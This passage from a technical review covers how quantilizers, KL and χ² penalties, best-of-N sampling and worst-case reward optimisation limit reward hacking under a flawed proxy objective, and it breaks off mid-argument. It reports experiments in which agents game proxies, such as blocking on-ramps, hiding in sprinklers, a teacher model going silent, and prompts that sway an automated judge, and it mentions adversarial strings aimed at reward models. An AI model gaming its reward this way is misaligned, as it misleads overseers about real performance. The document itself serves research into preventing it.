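Taylor's guarantee assumes that the proxy errs in one direction. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) drops this assumption. In this setting, the true payoff is the proxy payoff plus a hidden effect, which can be positive or negative. The base policy comes from human demonstrations, and its average hidden effect is at least −k. The reasoning is that a good teacher who leaves something out of the instructions will show it in the demonstrations. The policy with the best guaranteed payoff depends on what else the designers know.

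| Limits on the hidden effect | Policy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| It is never above some number b | A quantilizer |
| It is never below some number −L, but can be arbitrarily good | The maximiser or the imitator, depending on the numbers |
| None | The imitator |

In the first case, the guarantee is the quantilizer's expected proxy payoff minus [k/q + (1/q − 1)b]. At q = 0.1 the deduction is 10k + 9b, so even modest hidden benefits can cancel the gain from quantilizing. This is because the demonstrations may score well on average only because some actions do hidden good, and the quantilizer may drop those actions while keeping the harmful ones.

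Without limits on hidden effects, the damage can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the top-scoring action out of 1,000 has a hidden harm of a million, and a low-scoring one has a hidden benefit of a million. The base policy's hidden effects cancel, so k is 0. A 0.1-quantilizer takes the harmful action 1% of the time and never takes the beneficial one, so its expected hidden effect is −10,000.

Human actions may well be like this. A delayed email or a different route to work can change who meets whom, and the consequences can eventually be much larger than anything the person intended. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Taylor's inequality still holds in that case, but it includes only the harms. In the example, the average hidden cost under γ is 1,000, so the bound is 10,000, which is too high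 to be useful.

The objection is weaker if the hidden effects are unrelated to the proxy ranking, because they then cancel in the top fraction as they do in γ. The problem arises when the same feature makes an action harmful and gives it a high score. Designers can expect this wherever an agent can raise its score by tampering with the measurement.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) avoids the problem by assuming a limit on how many rewards are wrong. Its agent explores until it has visited every state, then settles in a randomly chosen state whose observed reward is at least 1 − √m, where m is the share of states with corrupt rewards. Rewards range from 0 to 1, so if 1% of states are corrupt, the threshold is 0.9. In the simple case where the agent can stay in any state, its average regret approaches zero as m does. But the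 method only works if no state is fatal, because the agent must visit every state before it becomes careful.

### Carey's three games

Carey also tested quantilizers on three modified video games and simulations. In each, a reinforcement learning agent maximised a proxy, an imitator learned from all the human demonstrations, and quantilizers learned only from the demonstrations with the highest proxy scores, with q as low as 0.01. In Mountain Car, the true reward was speed; in Hopper, it was staying upright and moving forward; and in Video Pinball, it was the game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball.

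| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy | What the maximiser did | Quantilizers compared with the imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of finishing | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 0.01, little different at larger q |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

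Quantilizers got a higher true reward than the maximiser in all three tasks, but plain imitation did better than quantilizers in two of them. Carey's claim in the abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore too strong.

The pattern of results also doesn't match the theory. Only Video Pinball satisfies the assumption behind the quantilizer's guarantee, because its hidden effect is never positive, yet the quantilizers did best in Hopper. Carey's explanation is that people who leaned further forward in Hopper also tended to hop better, so the demonstrations that scored highest on the proxy were good ones. Hopper therefore tests whether the proxy helps to pick out skilled humans, and provides little evidence about protection from a proxy that rewards the wrong behaviour.

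The agents were also only rough approximations of quantilizers. The top 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games, which is very little data for training a neural network. In Hopper, the agent used the network's average prediction for each joint's movement instead of drawing one at random. An average of several human movements may be one that no human would make, in which case the density ratio has no limit. The experiments show that filtered imitation can avoid the worst effects of a bad proxy, but they don't test the cap on the density ratio.

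### Sampling from a model of people

Nobody can write down the distribution of sensible human actions. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an essay on putting Taylor's idea into practice, suggests training a generative model on human behaviour or text and prompting it with the task. The designer can then quantilize by drawing many samples from the model and choosing among the best.

The simplest version is best-of-N, which draws N actions and takes the one with the highest proxy score. It can't pick an action it hasn't drawn, and the chance of drawing action a at least once is at most N × γ(a). Best-of-N therefore satisfies the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 1/N. In the example with 1,000 actions, best-of-100 picks the harmful action 9.5% of the time and has an expected proxy score of about 99.1. Both figures are slightly below the 0.01-quantilizer's.

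Developers already use best-of-N with language models, and it has the weakness that Taylor's second view predicts. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes it as vulnerable to reward hacking when the reward model is accurate only on typical samples from the base model. A larger N makes this worse. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robot's control model proposed candidate actions and a separate scorer chose among them. As N grew, the scorer increasingly chose candidates whose scores were too high. At N = 75, the researchers also tried drawing a candidate at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be drawn. This helped only modestly, and no single setting was best for both safe task completion and avoiding violations under every type of scoring error.

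Sampling also uses a lot of compute. Choosing the best of 1,000 samples uses about 1,000 times as much as taking the first, and selects an action that γ would reach one time in a thousand. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that a developer would probably gain more from a bigger model. One reply to the essay suggests training a second model on the filtered samples, which would avoid most of the compute needed at run time. But the second model could exceed the cap, and a participant in a 2026 discussion on Forethought's newsletter said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

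Prompting also weakens the safety guarantee. If the designer asks for the plan of an extremely capable person, and that prompt would occur with probability p, conditioning on it can make what follows up to 1/p times as likely. In a short note written after the experiments, Carey observes that language models can therefore count as quantilizers, but with a q as low as the chance that a human would write the prompt, so any guarantee is very weak. If that chance is one in a million and the designer then takes the best 1% of the answers, the density ratio can reach 100 million.

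### Imitations of people who would never do it

A learned model also differs from the people it imitates. Suppose operators would never disable a certain alarm, but a model of them, trained on limited records, gives that action a probability of one in 1,000. If disabling the alarm has the top proxy score, a 0.01-quantilizer based on the model disables it 10% of the time. That action's density ratio is 100 relative to the model and infinite relative to the operators.

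*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this gap can persist however much data the model has. The paper considers an ideal Bayesian imitator, which weighs every computable account of how the humans behave and gives more weight to accounts with shorter programs. For each account, there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts that the humans will maximise the proxy. Its program is only a little longer, and the data can't rule it out because the event has never happened. So when the event occurs, the imitator still gives some weight to the possibility that the humans would now maximise the proxy.

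Here the agent can exploit the same kind of doubt that Cohen and Hutter's pessimist used as protection. Cohen and colleagues state their theorem for agents that stay close to the imitator in KL divergence, but the proof bounds the density ratio, so it also applies to a quantilizer that chooses among whole policies. If the switch added ten bits to the program, the imitator would give maximising a weight of about one in 1,000, and a 0.001-quantilizer could put all its probability on maximising. A realistic switch would take many more bits, so the danger would arise only at a much smaller q.

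Their experiment used Mixtral, an open language model, as the base policy for a teacher and as the simulated student. The teacher was rewarded for how positive the student's replies sounded, and its policy's KL divergence from Mixtral over a whole conversation was capped at 10 or 20 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a steady 0.5. GPT-3.5-turbo rated the original model's conversations better than the 20-nat teacher's 88.7% of the time, and better than the 10-nat teacher's 84.7% of the time.

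A quantilizer with q = 1/22,000 would satisfy a limit of about 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep responding to a student's remarks with silence, so the agent had probably moved further from human behaviour than from the model. They acknowledge that Mixtral isn't a Bayesian imitator and that silence is simple for a different reason than the one their theory gives. Still, the agent found a simple pattern that the model was too likely to continue.

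Their remedy again takes the worst case over a set. The imitator keeps every account of human behaviour that remains plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. The true account is in the set with high probability, and when it is, the imitator gives no action more probability than the humans would. A quantilizer that obeys the cap relative to the imitator then also obeys it relative to the humans. In the alarm example, one plausible account on which operators never disable the alarm is enough to rule out disabling it.

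The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a human for help. The cube of this probability has a finite sum over all time, so requests become rare. But if the plausible accounts disagree completely about what a human would do next, every action gets a probability of 0 and the agent can only ask. Cohen and colleagues had no practical way to compute this imitator. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate the set, but hesitate to rely on such a group where a catastrophe is possible, because every model in it might miss the same plausible account.

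## Which kinds of caution protect against a mistaken objective?

A quantilizer stays near its base policy γ by capping density ratios. Language model developers more often subtract a penalty that grows as the agent's policy P moves away from γ. Each common penalty is a worst case over errors in the proxy objective, so a designer who picks a penalty also picks which errors to guard against.

Let U(a) be the proxy payoff of action a, and let c(a) be the amount by which it overstates the true payoff. Here c can be negative, which means that the proxy understates. Let L(a) = P(a)/γ(a) be the density ratio. If the designers know only that c belongs to some set 𝒞, the payoff they can count on from P is

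min over c in 𝒞 of E_P[U − c] = E_P[U] − max over c in 𝒞 of E_γ[L × c].

The last term is the penalty. Taylor assumes that c is never negative and averages at most k under γ. Under this assumption, the penalty equals k times the largest density ratio, and the best policy is a quantilizer.

Suppose the designers know instead that c averages zero under γ and has a standard deviation of at most s. Subtracting 1 from L then changes nothing, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

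E_γ[L × c] = E_γ[(L − 1) × c] ≤ s × √E_γ[(L − 1)²] = s × √χ²(P‖γ).

An adversary reaches this limit by making c proportional to L − 1, so the penalty is s times the square root of the χ² divergence.

A third assumption limits an exponential moment of the error: E_γ[exp(c/β)] ≤ 1 for some β > 0. Call the left-hand side Z, and let Q(a) = γ(a) exp(c(a)/β)/Z. The algebra behind the entropic value's dual representation gives

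KL(P‖γ) = KL(P‖Q) + E_P[c]/β − ln Z.

Since KL(P‖Q) is never negative and Z is at most 1, E_P[c] ≤ β × KL(P‖γ). The two sides are equal when c = β ln L. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) proves this for agents that act over many steps, along with similar results for a wider family of divergences.

| What the designers assume about c under γ | Penalty | Worst error | Density ratio of the best policy |
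|---|---|---|---|
| Never negative, average at most k | k × largest L | All on the action with the largest L | The same for every action above a threshold, 0 below |
| Average 0, standard deviation at most s | s × √χ² | Proportional to L − 1 | Rises in a straight line above a threshold, 0 below |
| E_γ[exp(c/β)] ≤ 1 | β × KL | β ln L | Proportional to exp(U/β) |

In the earlier example, where the top-scoring of 1,000 actions does hidden harm of 1,000, the guaranteed payoff depends heavily on what the designer assumes about the error. The harm averages 1 under the base policy γ. A designer who knows this, and knows that no action does hidden good, can guarantee a payoff of about 85.9 with a quantilizer. The standard deviation of the harm is about 31.6, compared with 28.9 for the proxy scores. A designer who knows only the average and standard deviation of the error can do no better than imitate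 γ, which guarantees 49.05, because a bound on the variance does not rule out large hidden benefits that the agent might give up by leaving γ.

### KL-regularised training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a trained language model, which serves as the base policy. Developers fit a reward model r to people's judgements of its responses, then train the language model to maximise E_P[r] − β × KL(P‖γ). The best policy multiplies the base probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales, and the maximum is

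β ln E_γ[exp(r/β)].

This is the entropic value with −1/β in place of θ, which makes the agent's risk aversion negative. If the scores of the base policy's responses follow the distribution of Risky, the formula gives about 19 at β = 20, while the entropic value at the matching θ of 0.05 is about −41. Like a quantilizer, a KL-regularised agent moves probability towards high scores, so it is optimistic about its proxy, and more so as β falls.

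By the argument above, the same figure, β ln E_γ[exp(r/β)], is also a guaranteed minimum for the agent's true expected payoff under every error with E_γ[exp(c/β)] ≤ 1. How reassuring this is depends on how rare large errors are, because the condition allows the proxy to overstate by t or more in at most a share exp(−t/β) of the base policy's responses. An overstatement of 10β can affect no more than one response in 22,000. The harm of 1,000 in the example affects one action in 1,000, so β would have to be at least 145 for the guarantee to cover it. At that setting the agent's average proxy score is only about 56, little better than the base policy's 50.

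When the agent acts over many steps and the penalty compares its choices state by state, Brekelmans and colleagues' version of the condition applies in each state separately. The overstatement then can't average more than zero in any state. So the penalty protects against a proxy that gives the wrong action the highest score in a given state, but not against one that scores every action there too highly, as happens when a broken sensor always records success.

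### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that KL regularisation can fail completely if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. In that case, however tight the limit on KL divergence, some policy within it has an arbitrarily high average proxy score but a true value no higher than the base policy's.

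Such a policy copies the base policy γ almost all the time and very occasionally does something with an enormous error. Suppose that under γ the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. Raising the chance of an error above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to one in 10,000 adds at least 100 to the average proxy score, but the KL divergence from γ is only about 0.003 nats. If the probability fell as exp(−t) instead, the same change would require a KL divergence of about 100 nats.

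Kwa and colleagues also proved that the agent's true value grows without limit as β approaches zero if the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit. They acknowledge that real errors are probably not independent of true value. Replacing the KL penalty with a quantilizer doesn't avoid the problem of heavy-tailed errors. If the errors are independent and their tail is heavy enough, responses that score above a sufficiently high threshold are on average no better than the base policy's.

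The two open reward models they tested seemed light-tailed. They also searched for text strings to which one of the models would give extreme scores. A policy that used the best string they found in 1% of its responses would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the base model and would gain about 0.02 in average reward. This is reassuring about those two models, but it is little evidence about the reward signals of later agents, which might come from markets or other heavy-tailed sources.

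The table of penalties suggests using a χ² penalty for heavy-tailed errors. An error that exceeds t with probability 1/t³ has no finite exponential moment, so no β is large enough, but its variance is finite. In the example, √χ² is about 100,000, so even with s = 1 the penalty would be about 100,000, against a gain of 100. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) gives a related result for the Rényi divergences, a family that includes a logarithmic form of χ². For any order above 1, a fixed bound on the divergence also bounds the average proxy reward. The proof requires tails that shrink at least as fast as exp(−t^p) for some p > 0, which covers many heavy-tailed distributions but not power laws such as 1/t³.

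### Best-of-N selection

Best-of-N, which returns the highest-scoring of N draws from the base policy, also limits how far the agent can move from that policy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) quotes an upper bound of ln N − (N − 1)/N on its KL divergence from the base policy. If no two responses tie, the bound is exact and the χ² divergence is (N − 1)²/(2N − 1).

| N | Largest density ratio | √χ² | KL divergence (nats) |
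|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 45 | 7.3 |

Going from 100 samples to 4,096 doubles the possible overstatement if large errors are as rare as the exponential condition requires, but increases it more than sixfold if designers know only the standard deviation of the error.

*Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) tests two gentler alternatives to best-of-N. The first adds random noise to every score before picking the highest. As N grows, it approaches the KL-regularised optimum, with β equal to the scale of the noise. The second, which Audrey Huang and colleagues proposed in 2025, accepts a response with a probability that rises linearly above a threshold score, as in the χ² row of the first table. Jain and colleagues drew 4,096 samples per question from a small language model, using three mathematics and science benchmarks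 and four reward models. Plain best-of-N was less accurate than the base model in four of the twelve combinations. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy from the base model for those four.

| Benchmark and reward model | Best-of-N | With noise | χ² rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Oasst | −5.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| GSM8K, Gemma | −1.9 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| MMLU, Llama | −12.7 | 1.9 | 4.7 |
| MATH, Oasst | −5.2 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

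In the other eight combinations, the χ² rule either beat best-of-N or came within 0.2 points of it, so it lost almost nothing when the reward model was good. It also beat the noisy rule in all twelve, though many of these differences are within the margin of error. The noise was also meant to protect the privacy of the people whose judgements trained the reward model, so this comparison doesn't isolate the difference between χ² and KL.

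Penalties of this kind have to measure changes in behaviour. A short edit to a prompt can change behaviour a great deal, so limiting the length of edits does not limit density ratios. Wahi reports a case in which a revised prompt raised an automated judge's approval rate for a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had picked up vocabulary that the judge tended to approve, but was no more precise at finding defects.

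### Correlated proxies

Designers seldom know the standard deviation of their proxy's error. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, instead start from the correlation r between proxy and true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. In their traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers, and the true goal is short commutes. Average speed is a reasonable proxy because it correlates with short commutes when people drive normally. But an agent trained to maximise average speed blocks the on-ramps, so motorway traffic flows freely while cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. Laidlaw and colleagues call this reward hacking because the agent earns less true reward than the base policy.

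To see how a correlation limits the error, measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy. Then

true reward = r × proxy + √(1 − r²) × W,

where W has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and is uncorrelated with the proxy. W is an error with a bounded variance, so the right penalty involves √χ². If a policy's average proxy reward is G standard deviations above the base policy's, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that its true reward rises by at least

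(1/r) × [G − √(1 − r²) × √χ²].

The χ² divergence in this bound compares occupancies, the share of time each policy spends in each state and action. RLHF instead compares the policies' choices in each state. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step makes choices close to the base policy's, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on choices alone can support a guarantee like theirs. Their method estimates the density ratio of the occupancies by training a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart.

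They tested the method on five tasks, including traffic and glucose. In the third, an agent set pandemic lockdown rules using a proxy that left out political costs. In the fourth, an agent watered tomatoes using a proxy that rewarded standing in a sprinkler, from which every plant looks watered. The fifth trained a language model using a small reward model as a proxy for a larger one. The table gives true reward (higher is better).

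| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on choices | χ² on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.7 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

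Most of the gain on the glucose task came from penalising occupancy, since a KL penalty on occupancy scored −48.9, nearly as good as χ². On the tomato task, most of the gain came from using χ², since KL on occupancy scored only 6.86. For the language model, occupancy and action penalties are equivalent because each prompt gets a single response, and the advantage of χ² over KL is within the noise. All the penalised results are somewhat optimistic, because Laidlaw and colleagues report the penalty strength that gave the most true reward, and a designer who can't observe the true reward couldn't choose it that way.

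### Optimising against the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the worst case exactly. Among all rewards with correlation r to the proxy, the lowest true gain is

r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²).

The bound follows from the decomposition above. W is uncorrelated with the proxy, so the adversary can't exploit the part of L − 1 that lines up with the proxy. That part accounts for G² of the χ² divergence, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality applies to the rest. Liu and colleagues prove that a policy's true gain is at least this bound if the true reward has the assumed correlation and the policy goes only where the base policy goes. Their agent maximises the bound.

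Suppose r = 0.8 and the policy gains one standard deviation of proxy reward. If χ² is 1, the guaranteed true gain is 0.8, compared with 0.5 under the earlier bound. At χ² = 2 the two bounds are almost equal, at 0.20 and 0.19, and at χ² = 4 both are negative. In a single choice, the agent can always guarantee some improvement by raising each action's probability slightly in proportion to its proxy score, which makes its true gain r times its proxy gain. In a longer task, the agent may be unable to reach the mix of states this requires.

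Liu and colleagues used the same five tasks, but their runs give somewhat different scores for the base policies. The last two columns show the worst case over correlated rewards, in standard deviations of reward under the base policy.

| Task | Assumed r | True reward: base policy | True reward: Laidlaw's method | True reward: max-min | Worst case: Laidlaw's method | Worst case: max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
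| Traffic | 0.3 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose (thousands) | 0.9 | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 0.4 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 0.4 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The max-min agent, trained to maximize its worst case, had a better worst case than Laidlaw's method on every task. It earned more true reward than Laidlaw's method on only two of the five tasks, but it beat the base policy on all five, while Laidlaw's method fell below the base policy on the pandemic task. Part of the improvement in the worst case came from longer training of the network that estimates density ratios. That change alone raised the worst case of Laidlaw's method from −27.5 to −8.8 on the glucose task, and to −1.1 on the tomato task, which was better than the max-min agent's.

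Every figure in the last column is below zero, although the base policy scores exactly 0 under every reward in the set. An agent that maximized its worst-case score would get at least 0, since it could always copy the base policy. So the training fell well short of its objective, and the theorem did not guarantee that any of the five policies would beat the base policy. They did so because they scored much higher under the true rewards than under the worst ones in the set.

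Restricting the set of possible rewards helps. Liu and colleagues also trained agents on the assumption that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars, with no negative weights. The worst cases over rewards of this form were positive, at 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic. They fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when the evaluation used the features of the true reward, some of which the agents hadn't seen in training.

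The results also depend heavily on r, the assumed correlation, which nobody has a principled way to choose. On the traffic task, the max-min agent beat the base policy's −1,004 with r at 0.3 or 0.4, but scored −1,034 with r at 0.5 and about −1,400 with r at 0.1 or 0.7. The poor score at 0.1 is another sign that the optimisation is unreliable, because assuming a low correlation allows for worse rewards and so should be the safe choice.

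The guarantee doesn't cover states that the base policy never visits. A correlation measured under the base policy puts no limit on the reward in such states, so the adversary can make it arbitrarily low. The worst cases in the table leave these states out. In the tomato task, the max-min agent spent about one part in 100,000 of its time in them, a twenty-fifth as much as Laidlaw's method. If each such visit reduced the reward by a million, the average loss would still be about 10. On the pandemic and glucose tasks, the estimating network found no unvisited states, but Liu and colleagues suspect that it may have failed to recognise them.

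A language model gives every permitted piece of text some probability, so its outputs always stay within the base policy's support, but the density ratios can still be extremely large. For example, the adversarial string that Kwa and colleagues found had a probability of about e^(−1,340) under the base model.

### CVaR over reward functions

Sometimes designers know more about their objective than how large its error might be. Human demonstrations or comparisons rule out some reward functions, and Bayes' rule gives each remaining one a posterior probability. In 2020 Daniel Brown, Scott Niekum and Marek Petrik proposed applying CVaR to this posterior. For each policy π, the agent computes the expected return J(π, R) under each reward function R, then averages the lowest returns, which together make up a share α of the posterior probability.

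Suppose the designers are 95% sure that a plan is worth 20, and think there is a 5% chance that their proxy has missed a harm that makes it worth −100. Another plan is worth 10 either way. These are the numbers for Risky and Safe, so at α = 10% the agent values the first plan at −40 and turns it down. This agent applies the risk measure to the designers' doubts about the objective, so it protects against a hidden harm, unlike the CVaR agent in the last section, which looked only at the proxy. But it isn't cautious about ordinary bad luck, because J already averages over it. If the agent were certain of its objective and faced the original gamble, it would take Risky.

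This agent can hedge by tossing a coin to choose between plans, as with the urn of unknown composition, because it averages over the toss before applying CVaR. For example, there might be two equally likely reward functions, with plan A worth 10 under the first and 0 under the second, and plan B worth 0 under the first and 10 under the second. Each plan has a 50% CVaR of 0, while a fair coin toss between them has a 50% CVaR of 5.

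Like any CVaR, this one doesn't account for possibilities outside the model, so it gives no protection if the designers never considered the true reward function. The set of correlated rewards has no such gap in the states that the base policy visits, but it contains many rewards that no designer would intend. The CVaR agent also becomes less cautious as feedback narrows the posterior, which is right if the true reward is among the candidates and dangerous otherwise.

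### Ensembles of reward models

As α approaches zero, CVaR over a posterior becomes the worst case over every reward function that remains possible. Developers often approximate this by training an ensemble of reward models and using the lowest score. In the coin example, taking the minimum separately for each response gives both plans, and the toss between them, a score of 0, while taking it once for each whole policy gives the toss a score of 5. Taking the minimum for each response is simpler and never less cautious, but it ignores the benefit of hedging.

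Liu and colleagues included an ensemble in their language-model task, but it averaged the scores of its five reward models instead of taking the lowest, so it doesn't test worst-case selection. Its true reward was 16.12, compared with 15.97 for the base policy, 16.32 for the max-min agent and 16.51 for Laidlaw's method. Its proxy reward was the highest. The design came from a 2023 paper by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

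Taking the lowest of the five scores would help only where the models disagree. The five models started from the same small pretrained model, learned from the same data, and differed only in their random seeds. If all five overrate the same bad response, the lowest score is also too high.

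## Can an agent stay consistently cautious over many steps?

All the rules so far value a plan once, before it starts. An agent that acts over many steps learns as it goes and can reapply the same rule at each step to the rest of the plan. Its later valuations may then contradict its earlier ones, even when it could have foreseen the contradiction from the start.

A time-consistent agent never prefers one payoff now if it is certain to value another at least as highly at the next step. Let V_t(X) be the value the agent gives to the final payoff X at step t, using everything it knows by then. V is time-consistent if V_t(Y) ≥ V_t(X) whenever V_{t+1}(Y) ≥ V_{t+1}(X) in every possible case. *A survey of time consistency of dynamic risk measures* (Bielecki, Cialenco and Pitera, 2016) traces the idea to the economist Tjalling Koopmans's 1960 work on utility. It also links the idea to Bellman's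 principle of optimality, which lets a planner find the best policy by working backwards from the last step.

### Two coins

Someone tosses two fair coins, one after the other, to settle two gambles, X and Y. If the first coin lands heads, X pays 0 or 20 depending on the second coin, and Y pays 1. If the first lands tails, X pays 20 and Y pays 21.

An agent that uses the 50% CVaR strongly prefers X before the first toss. X pays 0 with probability ¼, so the worst half of its cases is split equally between 0 and 20, and X is worth 10. The worst half of Y's cases all pay 1, so Y is worth 1. But after the first toss, the agent will prefer Y whichever way the coin lands. After heads, X is worth 0 and Y is worth 1, and after tails, X is worth 20 and Y is worth 21.

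A trader could exploit this. Before the first toss, an agent that owns Y would pay almost 9 to exchange it for X. After the toss, it would pay almost 1 to change back, whichever way the coin lands. It then owns Y again and is nearly 10 poorer.

The cause is the cap on density ratios, which at the 50% level lets the adversary in the dual representation at most double the probability of any outcome. Before the tosses, this limit applies to both coins together. An agent that recalculates after heads lets the adversary double probabilities again for the second coin, although the first toss has already gone badly. To stay consistent with its original reasoning, the agent would have to treat heads as the bad half of the cases and judge X and Y by their means after heads, which are 10 and 1.

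An agent using CVaR can also reject a plan today that it is certain to accept tomorrow. *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 2002) gives an example in which a payoff is 10 in about 98% of cases and 2.5 or 0 in the rest. Its 1% CVaR is 0.625 at the start but 1 after either possible first step. If the project also costs 0.8, the agent values it at −0.175 and turns it down, even though it knows that it will value the project at 0.2 after the first step whatever happens. CVaR therefore violates even some of the weakest forms of time consistency described in *Dynamic risk measures* (Acciaio and Penner, 2009), which require only that an agent accept today what it is sure to accept tomorrow.

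The agent never makes the opposite mistake of accepting a plan that it is certain to reject at the next step. An adversary could leave the first step alone and save its whole allowance for later, so today's CVaR is never above the average of tomorrow's.

### Keeping to the first plan

The simplest remedy is commitment, where the agent picks the plan with the best CVaR at the start and carries it out whatever happens. Haskell, Gupta and Shao (2024), in *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes*, report an argument that such rules are easier to specify than the alternatives and closer to what people mean by an acceptable final outcome. But after heads, the committed agent holds a gamble that it now considers worse than a guaranteed 1. Something has to stop it from revising its plan, which is hard to ensure in an agent designed to plan.

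The agent can stick to its plan more easily if it remembers the target it started with. This target is the number c in the earlier formula that writes CVaR as a maximum over c, where any shortfall below c counts against the plan. In the example, 20 is a best choice of c at the start. If the agent keeps that target, it only has to minimise its expected shortfall below 20. After heads, the expected shortfall is 10 with X and 19 with Y, so the agent still prefers X and has no reason to break its commitment.

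In a longer task, the shortfall depends on the total payoff, so the agent has to keep a running total. It then plans backwards over pairs of a state and a running total. This method is correct but takes a lot of computation, because the running total can take any value and each starting level α needs its own calculation. The agent is also indifferent between payoffs at or above the target. After tails, neither payoff falls short of 20, so the agent needs another rule to prefer 21 to 20.

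### A shortcut that fails

Many researchers have tracked the remaining risk level instead of the running total. The level always lies between 0 and 1, so a computer can cover the range with a fine grid. If the adversary multiplies the probability of the next state s by ξ_s, it uses up part of its allowance, and the level for the remaining steps becomes αξ_s. For a fixed policy this gives

CVaR_α(X) = min over ξ of Σ_s p_s ξ_s CVaR_{αξ_s}(X | s),

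where p_s is the ordinary probability of s and the adversary's probabilities p_s ξ_s sum to 1. In the coin example, doubling the probability of heads raises the level from 50% to 100%, at which the agent judges X by its mean.

In 2015, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* proposed using the same recursion to find the best policy, by choosing the best action for each combination of state and risk level. Many later methods adopted this approach, and some researchers applied it to motion planning for automated vehicles. In *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023), Hau, Delage and colleagues proved that it can fail to find the best policy, however fine the grid of risk levels is.

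In the counterexample, the agent starts in state A or state B with equal probability. In B it receives 10. In A it chooses between a guaranteed 0 and a gamble that yields −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. At the 50% level, choosing the guaranteed 0 has a value of 0 and choosing the gamble has a value of −14. The best achievable value is therefore 0, but the program returns 4.

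To see why, let z be the probability that the adversary gives to state A. The certain 0 is then worth 10 − 10z, and the gamble is worth the larger of 10 − 60z and 90z − 50. In the real problem, the agent commits to an action and the adversary responds, with z = 1 against the certain 0 and z = 0.4 against the gamble. In the program, the adversary picks z first and the agent then chooses the better action for that z. The adversary's best choice is z = 0.6, where both actions are worth 4. The program therefore rates the gamble as highly as the certain 0, although in the real problem the gamble is worth −14 and the certain 0 is worth 0. Changing who moves first swaps the maximum and minimum, and the same swap separates the two versions of pessimism in offline reinforcement learning.

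Godbout and Durand show that this kind of program never understates the CVaR of the policy it evaluates, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. They also prove that knowing the current state and remaining risk level may not be enough for an agent to choose the right action. In a similar problem with three actions, starting levels of 25%, 50% and 75% all lead to the same state with a remaining level of 50%, but each requires a different action. They advise training a separate policy for each starting level.

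VaR doesn't have this problem. Its decomposition takes a maximum over risk levels instead of a minimum, and the order of two maximisations makes no difference, so Hau and colleagues could derive a correct program for VaR.

### Nesting one-step measures

The agent can instead maximise something that is consistent by construction. Let σ be a risk-averse one-step value, such as the 50% CVaR. The agent works backwards from the end, using

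V_t(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + σ(V_{t+1}(next state)) },

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward. With σ = E this is ordinary dynamic programming. Andrzej Ruszczyński's risk-averse dynamic programming uses coherent choices of σ. Because σ is monotone, a plan that is better in every possible next state is also at least as good now.

Given cash additivity, nesting is also the only way to be time-consistent. Suppose Z is a payoff that simply pays V_{t+1}(X), an amount the agent will know at the next step. At that step Z and X have the same value, so they must have the same value now:

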